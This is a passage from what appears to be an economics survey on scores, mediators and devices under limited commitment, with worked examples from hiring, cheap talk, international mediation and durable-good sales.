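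That is a gain of 0.020, more than the 0.013 he gained from having the score at all. The gain lasts only while applicants don't expect him to look. If they know that he looks, the score has no effect on what he does, and the only equilibrium in linear rules is full disclosure, with a loss of 0.343.

The employer can do much worse while adjusting his weights than he would at the fixed point. Suppose he looks, announces the new weights, collects a fresh batch of marks and re-estimates. His weight on the assignment goes from 0.38 to 0.24, then to 0.42, then to 0.21. The swings grow until the weight alternates between 0.08 and 0.75, and his loss is 3.3 in the rounds with the high weight. Ball notes that play converges to the fixed point if both sides adjust continuously, so an employer who re-estimates should at least do it in small steps.

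A score usually has many users, and only some of them may see the raw marks it is based on. Suppose applicants know what share of employers see the raw marks but not which employers do. The score's weights stay the same, and each employer makes the best decision he can with the information he has.

| Share of employers who look | Loss for those who look | Loss for those who hear only the score | Average loss |
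|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 (a single employer who starts to) | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| 10% | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| 50% | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| All | 0.343 | 0.349 (a single employer who stops) | 0.343 |

In every row, an employer does better by looking at the assignment, whatever the others do. But everyone does worse as more employers look, because applicants distort more when they expect more employers to react to the assignment directly. When half of employers look, those who rely only on the score do about as badly as they would if it did not exist. When a tenth look, about an eighth of the score's benefit is lost. The score is therefore still useful when few employers look, but nothing in the employers' own incentives stops that number from growing.

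### When the gain is small

The two features in Ball's own example are much more alike. All the variances are 1, except the ability variance of the second feature, which is 4.

| Rule | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3764 |
| Best binding rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

The score cuts the loss by about 0.15 per cent, a quarter of the binding rule's reduction, which is itself small. The employer's temptation to look behind the score shrinks with the gain, since doing so would lower his loss only to 0.3758.

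The score's shift of weight helps much only if the features differ a lot in how much of their noise comes from distortion. Under full disclosure in Ball's example, distortion adds 11 per cent to feature 1's natural noise and 32 per cent to feature 2's. In the hiring example, it multiplies the assignment's noise by eleven and adds nothing to the quiz's.

A binding rule can also lower all the weights together, which a score can't do. If the two features are identical, with every variance equal to 1, this is the rule's only advantage over the score, and it cuts the loss from 0.3556 to 0.3550.

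The size of the gain also depends on how much distortion there is. The next table repeats the hiring example with different amounts of variation in applicants' ability to fake the assignment.

| Ability variance for the assignment | Full disclosure | Best score | Best binding rule | Cut in loss from the score | Share of the binding rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 1.1% | 61% |
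| 1 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 4.0% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.329 | 0.326 | 3.9% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.420 | 0.410 | 0.409 | 2.5% | 89% |

As in the one-feature model, the gain is largest in between, where the assignment is badly compromised but still informative.

If the ability variance kept growing, all three losses would approach 0.5, the loss from using the quiz alone. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that this result extends well beyond linear rules. Their employer hires a fixed share of applicants. He sees each applicant's qualifications and a report that she can inflate, perhaps with the help of generative AI, and he can commit to any hiring rule, including one that offers a choice of lotteries. As faking ability varies more among applicants with the same qualifications, the benefit of using reports vanishes under every such rule.

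In one example, an employer who hires the better-qualified half of applicants gets an average value of 1.375 per applicant. If he could also see their hidden quality, he could get 1.760. Let s measure the spread of applicants' ability to fake their reports. When s is large, the best possible use of the reports adds only about 0.01/s, after subtracting what applicants spend on inflating them.

Qian and Yu also find a simple rule that captures nearly all of that remainder. The employer hires the best-qualified applicants without asking for a report, and lets some applicants below the cutoff qualify by producing a very demanding one. In the hiring example, he would stop asking everyone for the assignment and offer it as a second chance to people with weak quiz results.

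### What holds beyond the example

In the hiring example, the noise from distortion in the final decision falls from 0.098 under full disclosure to 0.050 under the score and 0.045 under the binding rule. Ball proves that, under his usual assumptions about distortion ability, more commitment always reduces this noise, except that the score and full disclosure tie when a score cannot help.

Under full disclosure the receiver takes the senders' behaviour as given, and Ball shows that the resulting weights minimise the other errors plus half of the noise from distortion. The designer of a score accounts for the senders' response, so she minimises the other errors plus all of that noise. She has to choose an obedient score, but full disclosure is equivalent to one, so both problems can be solved over the same set of scores. Since the designer counts distortion twice as heavily, her score can't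 produce more of it than full disclosure does. Comparing the score with the binding rule is harder, because the binding rule can come from outside that set.

Ball also proves that, when features have independent errors, every weight is lower under the best binding rule than under the best score. Both sets of weights make σε²b + 2σδ²b³ equal across features. This common value is 1 − B under the binding rule and λ − B under the score, where λ is a number above 1 that reflects how tightly the obedience condition constrains the score. In the hiring example λ is 1.075.

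The score's total weight is higher than the binding rule's. If it were not, λ − B for the score would be larger than 1 − B for the rule, every feature would need a larger weight to match it, and the score's total would be higher, which is a contradiction. Because the total is higher, at least one feature has a higher weight under the score. The common value must then be higher too, and that raises the weight on every other feature.

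No such relation holds between the weights under the binding rule and those under full disclosure. Frankel and Kartik showed that with one feature, the best binding weight lies below the fixed point. With several features, some weights can be higher than under full disclosure. Here the binding rule gives the quiz a weight of 0.371, compared with 0.343 under full disclosure, because an employer who puts less weight on the assignment has more use for the quiz. If he could choose again after seeing the marks, he would raise the weight on the assignment to 0.39 and lower the weight on the quiz to 0.30. In Ball's example, the decision maker would want to raise both weights. Ball proves that the best binding rule always gives at least one feature less weight than the data warrant, but whether it gives another feature more depends on the case.

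### Which senders gain

The average salary is the same in every regime because the employer always sets it to match average quality. Applicants as a group therefore gain exactly what they save on distortion. Each applicant spends b₁²δ/2 on distorting the assignment, where δ is her ability to distort it. Applicants with a higher δ spend more because they distort more. Compared with full disclosure, average spending falls by 28 per cent under the score and by 33 per cent under the binding rule.

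The gains are uneven. Take applicants whose natural marks are average and who differ only in their ability to fake. Such an applicant ends up with the average salary plus

b₁²(δ/2 − average δ)

The next table evaluates this for an average ability of 8.

| Applicant's ability to fake | Full disclosure | Best score | Best binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.27 |
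| 24 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +0.27 |

The employer marks everyone down for the average amount of distortion, so faking hurts even an applicant who cannot fake at all. She gains most from the score. The applicant with an ability of 24 loses, as does anyone whose ability is more than twice the average, according to the formula. Nobody in Ball's model is above that line, because its abilities are spread symmetrically around the average and can't be negative. In a population where a few people are extraordinarily good at faking, those few would lose.

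An applicant's natural marks also affect how she fares under the score compared with full disclosure. Before counting the change in what she spends, she gets 0.048 less under the score if her honest assignment is one point better than average, and 0.062 more if her quiz is one point better.

Senders may also disagree about whether a score or a binding rule is better. Ball notes that those with high distortion ability may prefer the score, since its larger weights spread decisions further apart. Good applicants may prefer it too. An applicant with average faking ability whose natural marks are both one point above average is 0.025 better off under the score, while one whose marks are both one point below average is 0.058 better off under the binding rule.

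A receiver who cares only about accuracy has no reason to notice much of what applicants spend on distortion. Suppose a new tool raises every applicant's ability to fake the assignment by 8. The variance stays at 10, so the weights and the accuracy losses don't change, but average spending on distortion roughly doubles, from 0.40 to 0.79 under full disclosure and from 0.28 to 0.57 under the score. Qian and Yu also distinguish a common rise in faking ability from a wider spread. In their extreme example of the harm, an employer who demands costly reports hires exactly the people he would have hired without them, while those hired spend almost the whole value of the job on producing the reports.

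If the employer gave applicants' spending the same weight as his own loss, the ranking would change. With an average ability of 8, the sum of the two would be 0.739 under full disclosure, 0.613 under the score and 0.593 under the binding rule. Ignoring the assignment and using only the quiz would give a lower sum, 0.5. The best linear rule for this employer gives the assignment a weight of 0.10 and the quiz a weight of 0.45, which lowers the sum to 0.447.

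## Adding noise when messages cost nothing

A borrower who wants a better credit score has to do something about it, such as spreading her spending over more cards. A division manager who wants a bigger budget can exaggerate her prospects to head office without any penalty. The waiter's rule worked because wimps disliked beer, but the manager finds no message harder to send than another. In the standard model of this situation, an intermediary helps only by sometimes passing on the wrong message on purpose.

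That model is the simplest version of the one in Crawford and Sobel (1982). Only the sender knows the true state θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a decision y and loses (y − θ)². The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so she wants a decision higher than θ by b, her bias. The receiver can believe some of what she says because she doesn't always want the highest possible decision.

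*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares three ways for a decision maker to use what an expert knows. In direct talk, the two speak to each other, perhaps for several rounds, and the decision maker then decides. In mediation, the expert reports privately to a neutral third party, who recommends a decision. The decision maker is free to ignore it, so mediation involves commitment only to how information is passed on. In arbitration, the decision maker is committed to following the recommendation.

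### A bias of 0.2

| Arrangement | Decision | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| One round of direct talk | 0.05 if the state is below 0.1, otherwise 0.55 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| Best mediator | 0.2 if the state is below 0.2, otherwise 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16 | 0.053 | 0.093 |
| Best binding rule | The state plus 0.2, up to a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.021 |

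If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.2 to every one of them, so she can credibly say only whether the state is low or high. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) finds the dividing line by looking for the sender who is indifferent between the two messages. If the line is at c, the receiver chooses the midpoints c/2 and (1 + c)/2. A sender at c wants c + 0.2, which must lie halfway between them, so c = 0.1. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.8, which leaves no room for a third range. Nine senders in ten are in the upper range, where the receiver learns almost nothing about them.

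The mediator moves the line between the low and high groups to 0.2. Without random error, the receiver would choose 0.1 for the low group and 0.6 for the high group. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.4, which is closer to 0.6, so she and others just below her would claim to be in the high group. The mediator prevents this by recommending 0.2 after one in sixteen high reports.

Suppose there are 1,000 senders. The 200 with states below 0.2 have an average state of 0.1, and all of them get the recommendation 0.2. Of the 800 others, whose average is 0.6, 50 also get it. The average state among these 250 people is

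(200 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.6) / 250 = 0.2

The receiver therefore does best to follow the recommendation. He also does best to follow "0.6", because the 750 senders who get it have an average of 0.6. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6. Senders below her prefer 0.2 and can guarantee it with a low report. Those above her prefer 0.6, which they can get only with a high report.

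Random error helps here, although it could not improve a linear score. It helps because it raises the decision that follows a low report from 0.1 to 0.2, so senders with low states have less reason to exaggerate.

The mediator uses a rule that Blume and colleagues worked out for a faulty channel, and they identify three effects of the channel's errors. With a bias of 0.2, the errors move the line from 0.1 to 0.2, which would by itself cut the receiver's loss from 0.061 to 0.043. The errors also destroy some information, which raises the loss to 0.046. Finally, the receiver can't tell which low messages are errors, and this raises the loss to 0.053.

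The noise can be accidental. For example, senders with states below 0.2 could stay silent while the others send a letter that the post loses one time in sixteen. A receiver who gets no letter would choose 0.2. At this bias, any known error rate below 2/7, or about 29 per cent, gives the receiver a lower loss than one round of direct talk.

A mediator who adds no noise does not help here, whether the mediator repeats everything or censors part of it. If every report leads to a known message, the sender chooses the message by choosing the report, so she could have sent it herself. Goltsman and colleagues note that censoring can help when both sides have private information, because neither side could do it alone.

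### Letting the sender choose, up to a cap

Under the best binding rule, the receiver lets the sender pick any decision up to 0.8. Economists call this delegation. Senders with states up to 0.6 pick what they want, which is 0.2 too high for the receiver, and everyone above that picks 0.8. The cap suits the receiver because the average state among the senders who reach it is 0.8.

The receiver accepts an error of 0.2 in most states, and in return his decision rises one for one with the state. He could not do this without a binding rule, because when the sender asked for 0.5, he would infer that the state was 0.3 and choose 0.3. The sender gains more from the rule than he does, because she gets exactly what she wants in three cases out of five.

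Random error makes a binding rule worse. Melumad and Shibano had found that the capped rule is the best rule without randomness, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that it is still the best when randomness is allowed. If the receiver moved his decisions in the lowest states a little closer to the truth, senders in those states would claim higher states unless he made the higher decisions riskier. Senders who were truly in higher states would face the same risk, and the resulting errors would hurt him more than the better decisions in the lowest states would help.

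### Where the formula b(1 − b)/3 comes from

With the best mediator, the decision maker's loss is b(1 − b)/3, or about 0.053 when b is 0.2. Goltsman and colleagues use the two conditions that any recommendation has to meet and prove that no mediator can do better.

Obedience means that each recommended decision equals the average state among the senders who get it. The receiver's average loss L is then the uncertainty that remains after he hears the recommendation. The sender has the same loss plus the square of her bias:

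sender's average loss = L + b²

The sender's incentive condition gives a second expression for the same quantity. Because she can't gain by changing her report, her loss in each state depends only on her loss in state 0, which is ℓ₀, and on the average decisions in the states between. Adding up over all states, and using obedience again, gives

sender's average loss = ℓ₀ + b − 2L

Setting the two equal gives

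L = (b(1 − b) + ℓ₀) / 3

This holds for every arrangement in which the receiver is free to choose, including direct talk. With no talk, the sender in state 0 gets 0.5 when she wants 0.2, so ℓ₀ is 0.09 and the receiver's loss is 0.25/3, or 0.083. With one round of direct talk, she gets 0.05, so ℓ₀ is 0.0225 and the receiver's loss is 0.061. The mediator gives her 0.2, so ℓ₀ is zero and the receiver's loss is as low as possible.

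A designer can therefore judge any scheme of this kind by whether the sender in the lowest state is certain to get the decision she wants. Several schemes and mixtures of them meet this condition, so the best mediator is not unique.

### When more conversation does as well

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that two people can produce some useful randomness without a mediator by talking for longer. The two people need a lottery that neither can influence. For example, each can name a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and the last two digits of the sum decide the outcome.

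Suppose the bias is 0.1. The sender first says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.1, which is what the sender wants in state 0. If it is not, they hold a lottery. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends and the receiver chooses 0.6. Otherwise the sender says whether the state is above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it is not. In state 0.2, the sender wants 0.3. Claiming a higher state gets her 0.3 with probability 5/9 and 0.6 with probability 4/9, and she is indifferent between this and getting 0.1 for certain. The receiver's loss is 0.030, the same as with the best mediator.

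Goltsman and colleagues show that a conversation of limited length can match the mediator only if the bias is at most 1/8 (or so high that no one can help). To match it, the conversation has to give the sender in state 0 the decision b for certain, and they prove that everyone who ends up with b must then have a state between 0 and 2b. Consider a sender just below 2b. She wants nearly 3b and gets b. If she imitated senders with higher states, the receiver would choose something between 2b and (1 + 2b)/2. She stays in her group only if even the highest of these is at least as far from what she wants as b is:

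(1 + 2b)/2 − 3b ≥ 2b

This condition simplifies to b ≤ 1/8. With a bias of 0.2, a sender whose state is near 0.4 wants the action 0.6 but gets 0.2. She would get an action between 0.4 and 0.7 by imitating senders with higher states, so she does that instead. The mediator avoids this problem because some of the senders who get 0.2 from it have high states and would never have chosen that action.

Longer talk still helps when the bias is 0.2. In a second scheme from Krishna and Morgan, the sender first says whether the state is in a wide middle range, from about 0.14 to 0.97. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.55. If it is near one of the ends, they hold a lottery. About two times in five, the talk stops and he chooses 0.24. Otherwise she says which end the state is near, and he chooses 0.07 or 0.98. A sender who sees a state of 0.9 would like to claim it is near the top, but the risk that he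 chooses 0.24 deters her. The receiver's loss is 0.057, about halfway between his losses with one round of talk and with the mediator.

In *Straight Talk* (2017), Chen, Goltsman and colleagues extend this scheme to more rounds and find that each extra round lowers the loss for any bias between 1/8 and about 0.35. They consider only conversations in which one of the two possible messages at each step ends the talk. How well unrestricted conversation can do in this range is still unknown.

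The next table compares the receiver's loss at different biases.

| Bias | One round of direct talk | Best mediator | Best binding rule | Share of the gap the mediator closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 | 4% |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0130 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 | 45% |
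| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | No gap |

When the sender's bias is small, a mediator adds almost nothing, so a receiver who can bind himself should let the sender decide. At a bias of 1/8, or any other bias of the form 1/(2N²) where N is a whole number, a mediator adds nothing, because one round of talk already gives the sender in state 0 what she wants. A mediator is most useful at biases above 1/4, where one round of talk conveys nothing. Blume and colleagues find that in this range any amount of error is better than none.

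When the bias is 1/2 or more, the best binding rule caps the receiver's choice at 0.5. Every sender wants at least that, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. Since even a binding rule can't use the sender's information, a mediator can't either.

### A sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth

Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a higher decision when the state is higher, but a seller usually wants to sell whatever the state is. Corrao and Dai (2023) study senders like the seller in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* and ask when a mediator who can't check their reports is still useful.

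In the main example, a seller on an online platform has three potential buyers, two ordinary users and one specialist. The product suits either the ordinary users or the specialist, and only the seller knows which. It costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to a buyer it suits, so buyers purchase it if they think the chance it suits them is at least 1/3. The seller wants as many sales as possible.

Suppose that one product in five suits specialists, and that a seller has three possible buyers, two ordinary users and one specialist. If the buyers learn nothing, the two ordinary users buy. If they learn that the product is for specialists, only the specialist buys. If they think there is one chance in three that it is for specialists, all three buy. If the seller talks to the buyers directly, she can't get more than two sales on average, because she would always send whichever message sold the most.

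The platform can raise this to 2.33 with three messages. When the seller reports a product for ordinary users, the platform says "ordinary" two times in three and "could be either" one time in three. When she reports a product for specialists, it says "could be either" two times in three and "specialist" one time in three. A product described as "could be either" then has exactly one chance in three of being for specialists, so all three buyers buy it. Both reports bring the seller 2.33 sales on average, so she has no reason to lie. The buyers' combined surplus also rises, from 0.93 to 1.02.

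The scheme needs the message "specialist", even though it sells only one unit. If the platform never sent it, reporting a specialist product would always bring three sales, so every seller would report one. Corrao and Dai show that, apart from exceptional cases, a designer has to look for this pattern, in which some moderate change in the receiver's beliefs leaves the sender better off than she is with direct talk and a larger change in the same direction leaves her worse off.

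A loan applicant doesn't fit the pattern, because she gains whenever the bank thinks better of her. If messages are free and the bank has nothing to check them against, a mediator can't help the bank. The platform can't help either when more than two-thirds of products are for specialists. The seller then gets one sale by talking directly, and no belief leads to fewer, so the platform has no message that would reduce sales.

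Having to rely on reports also limits what a mediator can achieve. If the platform could test the products itself, it could bring the seller 2.6 sales. Corrao and Dai prove that a mediator never reaches the level that verified information allows unless direct talk already does.

### Mediation between two rivals

In the models so far, one side has private information and the other decides. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study two countries that each have private information and can each refuse a settlement. In their model, a mediator who can't enforce a settlement does exactly as well as an arbitrator who can.

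Suppose the countries dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each is strong with probability 0.6 and knows only its own strength. Two countries of equal strength would each get 0.4 from a war. A strong country would get 0.7 against a weak one, and the weak one would get 0.1. An equal split doesn't guarantee peace, because a strong country expects 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52 from fighting. A mediator who wants peace has to find out who is strong, but a weak country would want to pretend to be strong.

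The table gives the best arrangement of each kind.

| Reports | Arbitrator | Mediator | Open talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.63 to 0.37 | 0.7 to 0.3 two times in three, otherwise an equal split | 0.7 to 0.3 |
| Both strong | Equal split four times in nine, otherwise war | Equal split four times in nine, otherwise war | Equal split one time in six, otherwise war |
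| Chance of peace | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The wars between strong countries remove a weak country's incentive to lie about its strength. With the mediator, a weak country that tells the truth expects a payoff of 0.42. If it claims to be strong, it expects 0.63 against a weak rival and 0.28 against a strong one, which also averages 0.42.

A mediator can't use the arbitrator's settlement of 0.63 to 0.37, because a strong country offered 0.63 would know that its rival was weak and would fight for 0.7. The mediator instead offers a strong country facing a weak one 0.7 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time, which averages 0.63. The strong country accepts 0.7 because it could not get more by fighting. When it is offered 0.5, it can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong, since the mediator also proposes an equal split to some pairs of strong countries. The chance that the rival is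 weak is one in three, so fighting is worth 0.7/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.5, and the country has no reason to refuse.

The match between mediator and arbitrator depends on several features of the model:

- **Arbitration is voluntary.** A strong country joins only if it expects at least the 0.52 it would get from war, and the arbitrator gives it exactly that. The mediator can divide the same average into offers that are each just good enough to accept. An arbitrator who could compel the countries to take part would impose an equal split and there would never be a war.
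- **The countries don't mind gambles.** A mixture of 0.7 and 0.5 is worth the same to them as a certain 0.63. With Sobel and Crawford's squared losses, replacing a decision with a gamble that has the same average hurts both sides.
- **A country can only accept or fight.** The receiver in the earlier model can adjust his decision by any amount, so he corrects every recommendation that isn't exactly the average state. A country that dislikes a proposal has only war to turn to.

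The mediator's advantage over open talks comes from confidentiality. In open talks, a weak country that admits its weakness always gets 0.3 against a strong rival. With a mediator it sometimes gets 0.5, because the rival never learns that it is weak. A weak country therefore loses less by admitting its weakness, and fewer wars are needed to deter lying.

With these payoffs, the mediator does better than open talks only if the chance that a country is strong is between 1/2 and 2/3. Below 1/2, the best mediator reveals everyone's strength anyway, and above 2/3 an equal split is enough to keep the peace. Hörner and colleagues also find that the mediator has an advantage whenever war is destructive enough.

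They suggest that this may explain why mediation is so common. Mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990. These figures don't test the theory, because mediators also bring money, pressure and guarantees, which the model leaves out. The result also depends on what the countries are hiding. Fey and Ramsay found that private meetings were no better than open talks in a model where each country's secret is its own cost of war. A rival's cost doesn't change what a country would get by fighting, so a mediator gains nothing by concealing it.

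Private meetings can also work by controlling what each side learns about its own interests. *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) considers a buyer and a seller who don't yet know what an asset is worth to them. In its example, both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the mediator fixes a price of 0.5. The mediator lets each party find out privately whether their value is at one of the extremes, then moves inwards. Whoever discovers their value first decides whether to trade. If the asset is worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.8 to the seller, the buyer finds out first and buys. The asset always goes to whoever values it more, which no single round of disclosure and trade can achieve in general. But the seller here gives up something worth 0.8 for 0.5, so the procedure works only if both have agreed beforehand to accept the other's decision.

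The mediator between the two countries also needs to be able to commit. When both say they are strong, the mediator has to walk away five times in nine, knowing that war will follow and that both would accept an equal split. If the countries expected the mediator to keep trying, weak ones would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than open talks. An arbitrator without that commitment does worse still, because no form of arbitration exists that both countries would agree to enter.

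## Decisions that will be made again

A decision maker often deals with the same person more than once. He may be able to commit to today's decision, through a price tag or a signed contract, but not to next year's. He will use what he learns about her today when he makes next year's decision. She knows this, so she has a reason to hide information from him.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the idea to Soviet planners, who set each enterprise's next target from the level it had already reached. A manager who beat this year's target got a harder one the year after. Weitzman modelled how enterprises respond to a known rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole later let the planner choose each target freely instead of following a rule.

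A seller faces a similar problem. When a buyer turns down his price, he infers that she probably values the good less than he had hoped. He is then tempted to cut the price, so buyers who expect a cut wait for it.

### A sale over two periods

Suppose a seller has one durable good, worth nothing to him, and two periods in which to sell it. The buyer values it at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 1 otherwise. Both discount second-period gains by a factor of 0.9. The seller can commit to the price he posts today, but not to a price for the second period.

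If the seller could commit, he would post a price of 2 in both periods. Buyers with the higher value would gain nothing by waiting, so they would buy at once, and he would earn 0.6 × 2 = 1.20.

Suppose the seller makes no such promise and every high-value buyer buys in the first period. If a buyer refuses, the seller infers that her value is 1 and cuts the price to 1. A high-value buyer who waits for the cut gains 1, which is worth 0.9 to her today, so she will pay at most 1.1 now. The seller earns 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.02.

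He would do better to close the shop for the first period. He would then learn nothing, post a price of 2 in the second period and earn 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08.

The seller does better still by learning a little. Of 100 buyers, 60 have the higher value. Suppose 20 of those 60 buy at a price of 2 in the first period, leaving 40 buyers of each kind. In the second period, a price of 2 brings in 80 from the 40 high-value buyers, and a price of 1 brings in the same 80 from all the remaining buyers, so the seller is willing to stay at 2. High-value buyers then do equally well by buying in the first period or waiting, so they are willing to split this way. The seller earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.12 per buyer.

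| High-value buyers who buy at once | Chance that a buyer who refused has the higher value | First price | Second price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 1.08 |
| One in six | 0.56 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| One in three | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1.12 |
| One in two | 0.43 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| All | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.02 |

Revenue drops abruptly once more than a third of the high-value buyers reveal themselves, because the seller then prefers to cut his price and these buyers foresee the cut.

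No other arrangement for the first period would earn more than 1.12. Let H and L be the chances that a high-value and a low-value buyer get the good, with a second-period sale counted at 0.9. A high-value buyer can always behave as if her value were 1, so the seller has to leave her a gain of at least L. His revenue is therefore at most

0.6(2H − L) + 0.4L = 1.2H − 0.2L

With commitment, H is 1 and L is 0. Without it, the seller can sell to a low-value buyer who is still there in the second period at a price of 1, which costs him 0.45 in revenue because he must then leave surplus to high-value buyers. Or he can keep one high-value buyer waiting alongside her, which makes him willing to hold the price and costs him 0.2. The second option costs less, so he uses it for every low-value buyer and loses 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

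If both sides were less patient, they would lose more from delay. If they valued a second-period gain at less than 0.8 times the same gain in the first period, the seller would do better to let every high-value buyer reveal herself immediately.

The calculation also assumes that high-value buyers look ahead. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) studies a seller without commitment who faces some buyers who do and some who don't. Suppose half of the high-value buyers in the example take any price up to their value as soon as they see it. They buy at 2, the seller cuts the price to 1 for everyone else, and he earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.23, which is more than he would get by holding the price at 2. The high-value buyers who look ahead get the good for 1 because the seller cuts the price once the others have bought.

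### Why a deadline matters

The seller can hold his price in the second period because there is no third period. Coase pointed out in 1972 that the monopolist of a durable good competes with his own later prices, and a seller with no deadline always faces this competition.

Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, study a seller who can keep trying to sell indefinitely to a buyer with two possible values. They let the seller use any mechanism in each period, and prove that a sequence of falling posted prices is best for him. With the numbers above, he charges 1.1 and then 1, and earns 1.02. If 80 per cent of buyers had the higher value, he would start at 1.19 and then charge 1.1 and 1.

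Patience helps the seller when there are two periods but hurts him when there is no deadline. If both sides value next period's gains at 0.99 of this period's, he earns 1.19 with the two-period deadline and 1.002 without one, barely more than from selling to everyone at 1 on the first day. Being able to set a credible last day is therefore worth almost as much to him as being able to commit to his prices.

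### Why truthful reports stop working

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only truthful reports, but it relies on his promise to use them only as agreed. If he can commit to today's decision but not tomorrow's, a truthful report puts him in the same position as the seller who learns everything at once, and he earns at most 1.02 in the example.

Bester and Strausz found a replacement in 2001. They showed that the designer still needs only as many messages as there are types, as long as he looks for outcomes that could not be better for him without being worse for the sender. But the sender may have to misreport some of the time. In the example, the two messages are "my value is 2", which means buying now, and "my value is 1". Buyers whose value is 2 say it is 1 two times in three.

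This method is awkward to use because the designer has to work out how often each type will lie, which depends on what he will do next, which depends on how often each type lies. It also doesn't extend to a continuous range of types or to relationships without an end.

In 2007 Bester and Strausz let the designer put a noisy device between himself and the sender. The sender can then report truthfully, because the device blurs her report before it reaches him. They proved this for a single round of communication, but did not say what messages the device should send.

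### A device that reports a belief

*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) answers that question. In each period the sender privately reports her type to a device. The device produces a belief about her type for the designer, and that period's decision depends only on this belief. Both sides see the belief and the decision, but the designer never sees the report.

They prove that devices of this kind can reproduce any equilibrium outcome that the designer could reach with any other mechanism. The sender always takes part and reports truthfully, and the stated belief is always correct given how the device works. The designer's problem then comes down to choosing how often the device states each belief and what happens today at each one, under four conditions:

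- **Consistency.** The beliefs, weighted by how often the device states them, average to the prior.
- **Truthfulness.** No type gains by reporting another type.
- **Participation.** Every type does at least as well as she would by staying out.
- **Optimal decisions later.** Whatever the designer does next is best for him given the stated belief.

The last condition is a form of obedience in which the designer himself must be willing to follow the device one period later.

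In the two-period sale, the best device states a belief of 1 in 20 cases out of 100 and a belief of 1/2 in the other 80. These average to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the prior. At a belief of 1 the good changes hands at a price of 2, and at a belief of 1/2 nothing happens. How the device treats each report follows from Bayes' rule. The chance that it assigns belief μ to a type is

(probability of the type under μ) × (frequency of μ) / (prior probability of the type)

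A buyer who reports 2 leads to a belief of 1 with probability 1 × 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three. The device sells to a third of these buyers and turns away the rest, along with everyone who reports 1. The seller can't tell which of the rejected buyers reported 2, so he posts a price of 2 in the second period.

The table of revenues shows what a designer chooses when he picks a device. In the older approach, buyers' own behaviour determined what share of them revealed themselves. Here the seller sets that share directly, at the highest level that leaves him willing to hold his price.

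The device does the same job as the waiter. Of the 80 buyers it has turned away, 40 have told it that they would pay 2, and the seller would gain by knowing which ones. Doval and Skreta prove that he would gain nothing by asking buyers later what they told the device. But Doval and Skreta assume that he can commit to the device for the current period, which includes not looking inside it.

They also explain why the device should state beliefs. It could instead recommend a decision for today and a plan for every later period, but later decisions come from later devices, which would need plans of their own, and in a relationship with no final period the description would never be complete. A belief sums up everything from the past that matters about the sender's type. It does not determine which of several equilibria the two sides will play from then on, so they also need a random draw that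 both can see.

*Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) shows that in a two-period problem the designer needs at most one belief for each type, plus one for each participation or truthfulness condition that holds with equality. When the sender can pay money and the standard method of solving such problems applies, one belief for each type is enough, as in the sale.

### When the device earns its keep

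The device earns the seller 1.12, which he can also get by posting a price of 2. At that price, high-value buyers don't care whether they buy now or later, so they can do the randomizing themselves. Doval and Skreta find the same equality in the sale without a deadline. A posted price makes some buyers act as if their value were lower, and a device turns some away. Either method keeps the seller from becoming pessimistic too quickly.

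With a continuous range of values and two periods, a seller can earn strictly more by using a device that turns some willing buyers away than by setting any sequence of prices. A buyer who gains by buying now will not choose to wait, so only the device can keep her in the pool of buyers for the second period. Doval and Skreta suggest this as a reason for clearance sales.

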